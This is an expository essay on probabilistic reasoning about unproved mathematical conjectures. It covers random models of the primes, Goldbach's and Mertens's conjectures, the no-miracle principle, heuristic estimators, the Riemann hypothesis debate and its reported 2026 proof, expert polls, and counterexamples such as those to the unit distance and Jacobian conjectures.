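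Finally, an AI should look for quantities that grow extremely slowly. The typical number of different prime factors of a number near x is about log log x, which is 3.0 at 10⁹, 3.7 at 10¹⁸ and 5.4 at 10¹⁰⁰. Suppose a claim fails only for numbers with at least 16 different prime factors. The smallest such number is the product of the first 16 primes, 2 × 3 × 5 × … × 53, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁹, so a check of every number up to 10¹⁸ would find no counterexample. An AI that suspected prime factors were the problem could test that product first.

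## Random models that predict whether a claim should hold

After checking a claim in every case up to some limit, we still have to estimate how likely it is to fail above that limit. A random model can supply that estimate by treating a fixed mathematical object as if it were random. The best-known example models the primes. By the prime number theorem, the proportion of numbers near n that are prime is about 1/log n, so the simplest model makes each whole number n "prime" with probability 1/log n, independently of the others.

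This model would produce as many even primes as odd ones. Gowers describes the usual correction, which is to discard every number with a small divisor and raise the probability of the rest. If we discard only the even numbers, for example, each odd number near n gets probability 2/log n.

### Counting the ways to write a number as two primes

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The corrected model predicts how many such sums each even number has. The calculation for 1,000,000 is as follows.

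1. Split 1,000,000 into m and 1,000,000 − m. If the two parts were independent, both would be prime with probability 1/log m × 1/log(1,000,000 − m). Adding these products over all m gives 6,154.
2. Correct for divisibility by 2. Two independent numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, but here the two parts are both odd half the time, because their sum is even. Multiply by (1/2)/(1/4) = 2.
3. Correct for 3. Two independent numbers both avoid multiples of 3 with probability 4/9. Since 1,000,000 is not a multiple of 3, both parts avoid them for only one of the three possible remainders of m. Multiply by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4.
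4. Correct for 5. Since 1,000,000 is a multiple of 5, the second part avoids multiples of 5 whenever the first does. Multiply by (4/5)/(16/25) = 5/4.
5. Correct for all larger primes, which together contribute a factor of 0.939.
6. Halve the result, because each pair has now been counted in both orders.

The prediction is 5,417 ways, and the true number is 5,402. For 100,000,000 the model predicts 291,579, and the true number is 291,400.

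The correction for 3 also implies that multiples of 3 should have about twice as many representations as their neighbours. This is already visible among small numbers, with 7 ways to write 96 and 8 to write 102, but only 3 to write 98 and 5 to write 104.

Gowers considers this agreement much better evidence for Goldbach's conjecture than the fact that the conjecture holds up to 4 × 10¹⁸. A model that was wrong about the primes would be unlikely to predict such counts to within a fraction of a percent, so the match greatly raises the credence that the model is right. The model can also be tested on questions unrelated to Goldbach's conjecture. For instance, it predicts 440,368 pairs of twin primes below 100,000,000, and there are 440,312.

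### The expected number of Goldbach counterexamples

If the model predicts λ ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes, the probability that there are none is about e^(−λ). Just above 4 × 10¹⁸, where the computer checks end, λ is at least 1.4 × 10¹⁵. Adding up e^(−λ) for all larger even numbers gives the expected number of counterexamples among them, a decimal with about 600 trillion zeros before its first nonzero digit.

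The long computation makes almost no practical difference to this figure. If the checks had stopped at 10,000, the expected number of counterexamples above that would still have been less than 10⁻³⁰, so under the model all the later checks were almost certain to succeed. They are useful as tests of the model, particularly when they record the number of representations and not just whether there are any.

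An AI should not report a credence with 600 trillion nines, because the model may be wrong about some very large numbers. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.99 that the model is reliable for every larger even number, and a probability of 0.9 that Goldbach's conjecture is true if the model isn't reliable. Its credence in the conjecture should then be 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999, and almost all of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the model is unreliable.

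According to Gowers, Goldbach's conjecture could fail only if, for some enormous even number n, n − p were composite for every prime p below n. The primes would have to fit this pattern at n despite no sign of it at any smaller even number.

### The Mertens conjecture

A random model can also give a reason to reject a claim that has passed every check. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if n is divisible by a square greater than 1. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Let M(x) be the sum of μ(n) for all n up to x, so that M(10) = −1. Ivić's *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis* recounts that Franz Mertens proposed in 1897, based on numerical evidence, that M(x) lies between −√x and √x for all x above 1.

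Computers have since confirmed this for every x up to 10¹⁶. From x = 200 onwards in that range, the ratio of M(x) to √x stays between −0.6 and 0.6.

If we treat each nonzero value of μ as the toss of a fair coin, M(x) becomes a random walk. μ is nonzero for about 61% of whole numbers, so the walk has a standard deviation of √(0.61x), or 0.78√x. At any given large x, it lies outside Mertens's limits with probability 0.20. It crosses them infinitely often with probability 1, so the conjecture should be false under this model.

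Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985. They used the fact that the ratio M(x)/√x behaves like a sum of waves, one for each pair of zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The largest wave is only about 0.18 high, so many waves must peak together before the ratio can exceed 1. Odlyzko and te Riele proved that enough of them eventually do, without identifying an x at which the conjecture fails.

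The random walk model correctly predicted that the Mertens conjecture fails, but it described the data poorly. A coin-toss walk has roughly a 70% chance of crossing Mertens's limits each time x grows tenfold. Between 100 and 10¹⁶, x grows tenfold fourteen times, so the chance of no crossing is below one in ten million. An AI should have taken the data as strong evidence against the coin-toss model, then looked for a better one before deciding about the conjecture. The wave model fits the small values seen so far and still predicts that the conjecture fails, because the waves should eventually line up unless their frequencies are specially related.

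Ivić notes that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that M(x) grows no faster than x^(1/2+ε), for every ε above 0. This bound is weaker than Mertens's, and a random walk satisfies it with probability 1. The model that counted against Mertens's conjecture therefore counted in favour of the Riemann hypothesis. Mertens's conjecture would have implied the hypothesis, so disproving the conjecture removed one way for the hypothesis to be true. But anyone who already expected the conjecture to fail had little reason to lower their credence in the hypothesis.

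### Gowers's no-miracle principle

Random models predict what happens when there is no special reason for something else to happen. Gowers's no-miracle principle is that if an apparent miracle happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The no-coincidence principle is a version for events with a natural probability, and it applies to "outrageous" coincidences. Both principles connect a random model's predictions to belief, because the probability that a conjecture fails becomes the probability that there is a reason for it to fail.

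This turns the question into one mathematicians have experience with. They have seen many reasons for surprising patterns, and can judge how often such reasons exist and how soon their effects usually appear. A reason for Goldbach's conjecture to fail would have to keep the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes almost exactly as the random model predicts throughout the tables, then reduce it to zero at some larger number, and Gowers can't think of any such reason.

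Failing to find a reason is stronger evidence that none exists when the search was more likely to find one. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) compares Gowers's account with theorems about the difficulty of deduction, and argues that these theorems make the usual picture of mathematical practice look unreasonable. A reason may exist but be too long for anyone to find. Gowers suggests that greater coincidences tend to have easier explanations, which would make failed searches more informative, but he presents this as a pattern in experience, not a theorem.

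The principle also doesn't imply that every truth has a reason. The physicist Freeman Dyson, writing for Edge, proposed that no power of 2, written backwards, is a power of 5, and he thought this was true but unprovable. For example, 131,072 is a power of 2, but 270,131 isn't a power of 5. The digits of large powers of 2 look random. If we treat them as random, the expected number of matches with d digits is about 5/10^d, since on average 3.3 powers of 2 and 1.4 powers of 5 have d digits. After a check up to 100 digits, the expected number of later matches is below 10⁻⁹⁹. Nothing surprising has to happen for Dyson's claim to be true, so there may be no reason for it and no proof.

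### What counts as natural

For the no-miracle principle, Gowers roughly defines a miracle as an event that has a simple description and was very unlikely given the probabilities assigned beforehand. Low probability alone is not enough, because any particular string of six digits is improbable, but only a few strings would surprise anyone.

We still have to decide which descriptions count as simple. Six 9s occur in a row within the first 800 digits of π. The chance of this in random digits is about 0.0007, but six of any digit in a row would have been just as striking, and the chance of that is 0.007. Counting runs such as 123456 raises it further. Gowers finds the six 9s surprising, but not surprising enough to need an explanation. An AI that searches a large table for patterns should explicitly add up the chances of all the patterns it would have reported.

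Gowers also invents a rival to Goldbach's conjecture: no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes, but every other even number above 2 is. Every case anyone has checked supports both conjectures equally. But it would take an extraordinary coincidence for Goldbach's conjecture to be false or for the rival to be true, since the random model predicts an immense number of ways to write each of those powers as a sum of two primes.

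The rival also looks artificial because it contains an arbitrary constant. Gowers proposes that a statement is more natural the less it depends on such constants. He compares a true claim and a false claim about groups, which are sets with an operation resembling multiplication. The true claim is that if x² is the identity for every element x, the order of multiplication never matters. The false claim replaces x² with x⁵. The true claim is more natural because it can be restated without the 2, as a claim about groups in which every element is its own inverse.

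However, the natural guess can change with knowledge. If we place points in general position around a circle and join every pair with a line, one to five points divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The natural guess for six points is 32, but the correct number is 31. Each crossing of two lines involves four of the points, so the number of regions cannot grow faster than the fourth power of the number of points, which repeated doubling would eventually exceed. The simplest formula that fits the first five counts and respects this limit gives 31.

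Before drawing the sixth point in this case, Gowers assigns a credence of 0.75 to there being a neat exact formula for the number of regions, and a probability of 1/6 to getting 31 by chance if there isn't one. After he sees 31, his credence in a neat formula rises to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25/6), or 18/19.

He concedes that he has no definition of "miracle" or "nice formula" that would exclude every artificial example. This is a serious problem for an AI using a mechanical rule, because a badly chosen description can make almost any result look miraculous. It is less serious for claims like Goldbach's conjecture, where the description is short and people chose it long before anyone gathered the data.

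### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for a general method behind calculations like the one for Goldbach's conjecture. They treat two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they are related. They call a program that does this a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a list of arguments, and revises its estimate of the quantity as the list grows.

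The twin primes below 100,000,000 show how the revisions work. The estimator first treats whether n is prime and whether n + 2 is prime as independent.

| Arguments considered so far | Estimated number of twin prime pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 333,500 |
| n and n + 2 are both even or both odd | 667,100 |
| The same kind of argument for remainders on division by 3 | 500,300 |
| The same for 5 | 469,000 |
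| The same for every larger prime | 440,368 |

The true number is 440,312. The original estimate was about 24% too low. The first argument doubles it, making it about 50% too high, and the estimate then falls by a third. Every argument is correct, but someone who stopped after the first would have a worse estimate than the original. A later argument can reverse the effect of an earlier one, which doesn't happen with the steps of a proof, so a biased selection of correct arguments can mislead.

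Christiano, Neyman and Xu did not find an estimator with all the properties they wanted. One of their candidates handles formulas built from additions and multiplications by tracking averages and correlations as it works through the formula. In 2024 they and two colleagues proposed a further test, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors from arguments it has already considered. An AI can apply this test informally. If its estimates of a certain kind usually turn out too high, it should lower the next one.

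The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits that map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings. If such a circuit behaves randomly, each of the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros has a 1/2ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about 1,000 inputs should do this, so a circuit with none would be an outrageous coincidence.

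The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has a short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the program would accept no explanation for 99% of random circuits. It allows exceptions for the other 1% because a program that never accepted a false explanation would provide short proofs that no such input exists, and complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

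The Center studies ways to explain the behaviour of neural networks. In a forum version of the post, *a computational no coincidence principle*, the Center says its overall agenda depends at least partly on the conjecture, which it had not worked on directly for some time. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists and is easy to check, so an AI would still have to find one.

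### Arguments for believing the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a test of this reasoning, because mathematicians debated the evidence for more than a century before a proof arrived in November 2026. The zeta function has "trivial" zeros at the negative even integers. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, so they lie on a vertical line in the complex plane called the critical line.

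The most familiar argument for the Riemann Hypothesis comes from computation. A formula gives the total number of zeros up to any height, and a computer can count the zeros on the critical line by finding sign changes in a related function. If the two totals agree, there are no zeros off the line up to that height. Farmer (2022) reports in *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* that such checks had covered more than 12 trillion zeros.

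This was weaker evidence than it sounds. S(t), which measures how far the count of zeros departs from its smooth average, grows extremely slowly. Odlyzko warned that the zeta function's true behavior might not appear until S(t) was routinely above 100. The largest value anyone had calculated by 2022 was 3.345. Typical values near 100 would require heights of at least e^(e^20,000), far beyond the reach of any computer.

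Other arguments had more force:

- The random model of the primes predicts errors in the prime number theorem of about the size that the hypothesis allows.
- Mathematicians had proved that at least 40% of the zeros lie on the line. Gowers thinks a natural set of zeros would either lie entirely on it or scatter around it, and finds a mixture hard to imagine.
- The spacing of the zeros closely matches the spacing of the eigenvalues of large random matrices. This match led to precise predictions that computations then supported.
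- Peter Sarnak pointed out that mathematicians had proved several consequences of the hypothesis by other methods and disproved none.
- Analogous hypotheses for other zeta functions were already theorems, including those for curves and higher-dimensional shapes over finite number systems.

The random model and the checked zeros both describe the regularity of the same primes, so an AI should not multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were independent.

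### Ivić's doubts and Farmer's reply

Ivić gave several reasons to doubt the Riemann hypothesis, and Philippe Blanc later added another. Farmer answered five such arguments. Much of his reply uses random unitary polynomials, which come from random matrices and model the zeta function's behaviour. All their zeros provably lie on a circle, the counterpart of the critical line.

| Reason for doubt | Farmer's reply |
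|---|---|
| Some neighbouring zeros almost merge, and a slight change in the function would push them off the line | Random unitary polynomials also have such pairs |
| The Davenport–Heilbronn function resembles the zeta function but has zeros off its line | It cannot be written as a product over the primes |
| At great heights, the graph would have to consist of tightly packed spikes | The spikes must exist whether or not the hypothesis is true |
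| The errors in certain averages seem to grow too quickly | The pattern rests on two values, and other formulas fit them |
| A formula of Blanc's seems to conflict with very large gaps between zeros | A contradiction would more likely limit the gaps than refute the hypothesis |

Unitary polynomials show that near-merging pairs of zeros are compatible with all the zeros lying on the line. These pairs don't count against the Riemann hypothesis because, as Farmer also reports, they occur about as often as the random matrix model predicts. If they had been ten times as common, they would have been a reason for doubt. Farmer's general principle, that no fact that also holds for unitary polynomials can count against the hypothesis, is too strong, because evidence can be compatible with a claim and still be more probable if the claim is false.

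The argument from averages extrapolates from only two values, which can easily mislead. The conjectured exponents for the errors in the first two averages are 1/4 and 1/2. Ivić extended these to k/4 for the kth average, which would eventually contradict the Riemann hypothesis. Farmer notes that 3/4 − 1/2ᵏ also fits both values and does not contradict the hypothesis.

The Davenport–Heilbronn function was the most instructive objection. It has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function and infinitely many zeros on its critical line, but it also has a zero off the line, near 0.8085 + 85.699i. So neither the symmetry nor a large number of zeros on the line is enough to show that all the nontrivial zeros lie there. For values with real part above 1, the zeta function equals a product with one factor for each prime, which prevents any zeros there. Ivić doubted that this product's influence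 extended all the way to the critical line. Before the proof, nobody could rule out that he was right, which was a good reason to hold a credence below 1.

Farmer also observed that nobody had suggested a plausible way for the hypothesis to fail. That affects every likelihood ratio in this debate, because how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false depends on where the stray zeros would be. For example, if they were rare and all had real part 3/4, they would hardly affect the quantities that people had computed.

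### What the proof changes

AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by 19 October 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Under this hypothesis, all zeros of the zeta function lie to the left of some fixed vertical line with real part below 1. It follows from the full Riemann hypothesis, so by Pólya's basic pattern, the proof made the full hypothesis more credible. An AI that had given the full hypothesis a credence of 0.9, and the weaker one a 0.4 chance of being true if the full one were false, should have raised its odds on the full hypothesis from 9 to 22.5, which is a credence of about 0.96.

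On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes with a given remainder. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files of the Lean version and found no errors. A second, independently written checker also accepted it.

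*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument in three stages:

1. Number theory gives an upper bound for certain sums over primes. The bound is x^(1/2+9ε), where ε can be as small as we like, and it holds throughout windows from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would leave a trace in these windows that the bound does not allow. So there is no such zero.
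3. The zeta function's symmetry would turn any nontrivial zero on the left into one on the right, so all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line.

The argument from analogous theorems has held up best. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's method for the function field version of the hypothesis, so the analogy suggested a reason the hypothesis is true as well as the right answer. Farmer had predicted that the deep facts in any proof would come from number theory rather than analysis, and the hardest stage of this proof does rely on number theory. The random model correctly predicted the exponent 1/2. The trillions of checked zeros remain weak evidence, even though the hypothesis turned out to be true.

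Ivić's conclusion was wrong, but his warning about the Davenport–Heilbronn function still applies to other claims. An AI that reasons by analogy should check whether the new case shares the features that the proof of the known case depends on.

The proof also shows that the reason a claim is true can be hard to explain briefly. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) announced three results, ordered from best to least understood, with this one last. The Lean proof was complete, but Rubinstein's draft of a readable account, 265 pages long on 22 November, still depended on thirteen unproved hypotheses. None of the evidence for the hypothesis indicated when a proof would come. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters a week earlier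 had still expected one in 2035.

The generalized Riemann hypothesis also limits how badly the random model can fail for Goldbach's conjecture. In the 1920s, G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood showed that, if the hypothesis holds, the number of counterexamples up to x grows no faster than x^(1/2+ε). Counterexamples would then make up a vanishing share of the even numbers, which mathematicians have since proved without the hypothesis. Neither result rules out a single enormous counterexample.

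### Hidden structure

A random model fails when the object has structure that the model leaves out. Consider whether n⁴ + 4 is ever prime for n above 1. No single prime divides all its values, and the plain 1/log model predicts about 44 primes for n from 2 to 1,000. There are none, because

n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2n + 2)(n² − 2n + 2)

and both factors are greater than 1 when n is. In the terms of Christiano, Neyman and Xu, one short argument reduces the estimate from 44 to 0.

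Structure can also bring a number very close to an integer, as with e^(π√163). Another example is (1 + √2)³⁰. Adding the tiny number (1 − √2)³⁰ to it cancels every term that contains √2 and leaves an integer.

An AI that compared the model's prediction for n⁴ + 4 with a quick computation would know that the model was missing something, even before finding the factorisation. If the model were right, the chance of finding no primes where it predicts 44 would be about e^(−44).

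This test is much weaker when the expected number of cases is small. Two claims about sums of powers show why:

- No positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³.
- No positive whole numbers satisfy a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴.

In both cases, a random model in which a sum of powers is no more or less likely than its neighbours to be another power predicts a slowly growing number of solutions. For the cubes it predicts about 0.7 for each extra digit, and for the fourth powers about 0.2. Euler believed both claims. He was right about the cubes, whose algebraic structure rules out every solution. He was wrong about the fourth powers. The smallest solution is

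95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

which is close to where the model would lead us to expect the first one. Before the solution appeared, an unsuccessful search up to 100,000 could hardly have distinguished the two cases. The model predicted only about one solution in that range for the fourth powers, and about three for the cubes.

Correcting for small divisors still leaves some errors. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that, even among arbitrarily large numbers, some short intervals contain more primes than the simple 1/log model predicts, and others contain fewer. This happens because the multiples of small divisors are spread unevenly across such intervals. A model that is accurate for counts over long ranges can therefore be wrong about short ones, so an AI should check the model on the kind of question it intends to answer.

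For a new conjecture, the AI should first look for factorisations, forced remainders and symmetries, and then compare the random model's predictions with actual counts. It should also leave some probability for structure it has missed. Suppose the model gives the conjecture a probability of 0.999999, but the AI sees a 3% chance that hidden structure makes the model irrelevant, in which case it would assign the conjecture 0.5. Its credence should then be 0.97 × 0.999999 + 0.03 × 0.5, or about 0.985. A good argument that no such structure exists would raise this figure, while a model probability even closer to 1 would barely change it.

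## Expert opinion and the cases where it was wrong

Specialists may know of structure that a random model leaves out, so an AI has good reason to ask what they believe. Their belief is evidence, with a likelihood ratio equal to the share of true claims they believe divided by the share of false claims they believe. If they believe 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, the ratio is 3, which raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.75. To estimate those shares, we need opinions that specialists recorded before anyone knew the answers.

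### Polls and numerical estimates

Gasarch has polled computer scientists and others about P versus NP three times. Hemaspaandra and Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* gives the results of the 2019 poll alongside the earlier ones.

| Poll | People who answered | For P ≠ NP | For P = NP | Share for P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
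| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

Most of the apparent rise in support for P ≠ NP, from 61% to 88%, came from the loss of "don't know" answers, of which there were 22 in 2002 and almost none later. Among people who chose a side, support hardly changed. These shares are also not credences, since P ≠ NP would have received every vote in the 2019 poll if every respondent had held a credence of 0.6 in it.

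Gasarch also separated people known to have thought seriously about the problem from everyone else. Of these experts, 99% believed that P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the others. The gap was much wider for P = BPP, which 98% of the experts and 60% of the others believed. P = BPP would mean that random choices never make the difference between a slow algorithm and a fast one. An AI that pooled all the answers would report 65% for P = BPP, which matches neither group.

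One question in the 2019 poll compared people's belief in P ≠ NP with their belief that a proof is far away. It asked them to imagine that three eminent complexity theorists come to their door, announce that somebody has settled the problem, and leave without giving the answer. Of the 89 people who replied, all believers in P ≠ NP, 72 would still bet on P ≠ NP and 17 would switch. Either choice can be reasonable. Someone with a credence of 0.95 in P ≠ NP has odds of 19 to 1, so they should switch if they think the problem was more than 19 times as likely to be settled if P = NP (q_F) as if P ≠ NP (q_T). Fortnow thought complexity theorists would have brought a proof of P ≠ NP, but he might have answered differently if the visitors had been experts on algorithms.

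Numerical estimates are rarer. In 2019 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published percentages for a list of open claims, including 80% for P ≠ NP, 70% for the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) and 25% for a stronger version called SETH. AI refuted ETH in October 2026, which also refuted SETH, so his estimates for the two had Brier scores of 0.49 and 0.06. In the 2019 poll, Paul Beame called it plausible that SETH was false even if P ≠ NP, and suggested that Gasarch ask about ETH and SETH next time.

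In 2023, Gowers ranked several claims by confidence, using words rather than numbers. He described mathematicians as extremely confident that Goldbach's conjecture is true and that the digits of π are evenly distributed. He thought P ≠ NP was almost certain, though less so than those two. His impression was that most mathematicians thought the Riemann hypothesis, since proved, was probably true. Andrew Odlyzko, who had computed many of the zeros, was agnostic. Gowers was least confident that factorising large numbers is hard, and thought people would not be too surprised by a fast method.

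The claims at the top of Gowers's ranking have support beyond failed attempts to refute them. One is that a random n-step path on a square grid that never revisits a point ends, on average, about n^(3/4) steps from where it began. Physicists found the exponent by non-rigorous methods, experiments agree with it, and mathematicians have derived it from a plausible assumption about symmetry. For P ≠ NP, Gowers cites Aaronson's observation that thousands of problems are NP-complete and thousands have fast algorithms, but no one has found a problem that belongs to both groups. In some cases, fast algorithms reach the exact limit that P ≠ NP would impose. For example, a fast algorithm can satisfy about 7/8 of the conditions in a 3-SAT problem, and Johan Håstad proved that one that guarantees any larger fraction would imply P = NP.

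Forecasting markets could provide another record of opinion, but a market has to pay out by some date, so its prices also depend on how soon people expect an answer. Suppose a share in "proved by 2030" costs 24 cents and a share in "disproved by 2030" costs 12 cents. Let q_T be the probability that the claim is proved by 2030 if it is true, and q_F the probability that it is disproved by 2030 if it is false. The prices fit a credence of 0.8 with q_T = 0.3 and q_F = 0.6, but they fit a credence of 0.4 equally well with q_T = 0.6 and q_F = 0.2.

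### The Hirsch and four-dimensional Poincaré conjectures

Some famous reversals overturned an opinion that was never unanimous. One example is the Hirsch conjecture about polytopes, the counterparts of polygons and cubes in any number of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that any two corners of a d-dimensional polytope with n facets, or flat sides, are joined by a path of at most n − d edges. A cube has 6 facets in 3 dimensions, and its opposite corners are 3 edges apart. The distance matters because the simplex method, a standard way to solve optimisation problems, moves from corner to corner along edges. In 2010 Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture by finding a 43-dimensional polytope with 86 facets and two corners more than 43 edges apart.

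A month after the announcement, Lipton's *Guessing the Truth* (2010) listed the conjecture among wrong guesses and described it as long believed. Gil Kalai, who had helped prove the best known upper bound on the distance, disagreed in a comment, saying that many people had believed the conjecture, many had disbelieved it, and many had done both. There was already evidence against it, because Hirsch had also proposed a version for unbounded shapes, and that version was false.

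Santos's polytope left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, under which the distance grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Kalai noted that even a bound proportional to n was still possible. The original conjecture implied the polynomial one, so its failure was a reason to lower one's credence in the polynomial version, but only slightly, because Santos's examples barely exceeded the old limit. AI disproved the polynomial version in November 2026.

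Topologists were also divided about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, without creases. In 2009 Michael Freedman and three colleagues looked for a counterexample by computer, which suggests they did not think the conjecture was almost certain. Selman Akbulut then proved that an infinite family of candidates, including the ones they had tested, were ordinary spheres. His proof was a reason to think the conjecture somewhat more likely, but it covered only one way of building a counterexample. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.

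### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance conjecture is a better example of a firm belief that turned out to be wrong. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid gives surprisingly many. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point far from the edge of the grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by that factor makes all these distances equal to 1. With the best choice in place of 65, the number of pairs is about n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. The exponent tends to 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3).

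Noga Alon writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that probably everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem. In the same collection, Gowers writes that he gave the conjecture a low probability of being false and thinks most people did too.

Gowers's reason was a version of Pólya's basic pattern. The unit distance conjecture says that no distance can occur much more than n times among n points. Since there are about n²/2 pairs of points, the conjecture implies that there must be nearly n different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had essentially proved this consequence, which made the conjecture seem likely to follow. But most people already expected the consequence to hold. If it had a 0.9 probability of holding even if the conjecture were false, its proof should have raised a credence of 0.8 in the conjecture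 only to 0.82.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The construction generalises Erdős's grid, whose points can be written as the Gaussian integers, the complex numbers a + bi with a and b whole. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems in which each number has f separate images in the plane, not counting mirror images, and then let f grow.

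1. Choose the numbers whose f images all lie within a fixed distance of a centre. There are at most A^f of them, for some constant A.
2. Find unit steps, which are numbers whose images all have length exactly 1. Adding a unit step to a chosen number moves every image by exactly 1, and often gives another chosen number.
3. If there are enough unit steps, the number of such pairs is at least B^f/2, where B is larger than A.
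4. Plot only one image of each chosen number. This gives n points with at least about n^(log B/log A) pairs at distance 1. The exponent is above 1 and doesn't depend on f.

Erdős's grid keeps f = 1 and gets more unit steps only by using larger numbers. The new construction needs number systems in which f grows without limit and the number of unit steps grows fast enough with it. Alon and colleagues use systems in which the prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors. Choosing one of k + 1 combinations from each pair gives (k + 1)^f products. These fall into at most r^(2f) classes, where r is fixed, so some class contains at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f products. Products in the same class yield different unit steps, so a large enough k gives as many as the construction needs. Mathematicians had known since the 1960s that suitable number systems exist.

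Their explicit version guarantees an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and the number of points has more than a quintillion digits, so nobody could have noticed it by studying small sets of points. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that Will Sawin has since improved on the result.

Thomas Bloom explains that people missed the disproof because finding it required someone to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a claim Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough number theory to find the right ones. If a good mathematician meets each condition with probability 1/5, given the ones before it, the chance of meeting all four is 1 in 625. Even 100 mathematicians working independently would then succeed with probability only 0.15. Their failure would be only 1.17 times as likely if the claim were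 true as if it were false, which is weak evidence for a problem that every specialist had considered.

Gowers thought a little about the problem and never tried to disprove it. He imagines guiding an expert to the proof with hints, the first of which is to look for a counterexample. Learning that the conjecture is false gives one bit of information to someone who thought proof and disproof equally likely, and log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, to someone who gave it a 5% chance of being false. An AI that routinely tries both to prove and to disprove a conjecture doesn't need this hint.

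### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map sends a point with n complex coordinates to another such point, using one polynomial for each new coordinate. Its Jacobian determinant, computed from the polynomials' rates of change, shows whether the map can be undone near a given point. The Jacobian conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the question in 1939, but according to *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution* (2026), Ludwig Kraus stated the conjecture in 1884.

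In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point to three different points. Anyone can check the three values by hand, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the example with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

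Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains the map as multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic Q to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different roots, and any of them could have come from L, so once we fix the relative scale of L and Q, three pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic. If we know one pair and change the cubic slightly, its roots move only a little, so we can still tell which root belongs to L. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally, provided L and Q share no root, but not globally.

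These pairs form a four-dimensional space, and Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of it. Most slices would have an awkward shape, but polynomial formulas turn one kind into ordinary three-dimensional space, and the multiplication map becomes Alpöge's example. Tao calls this part a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) uses a related mechanism, based on the tangent lines of a curve, to build counterexamples in every dimension above two.

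A blind search would probably have failed. A map of degree seven in three variables consists of three polynomials with at most 120 coefficients each, so there are at most 360 numbers to choose. The map's determinant can have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, and all of them must vanish, which gives up to 1,329 equations to satisfy. A random model that treated the equations as independent would have predicted no solutions.

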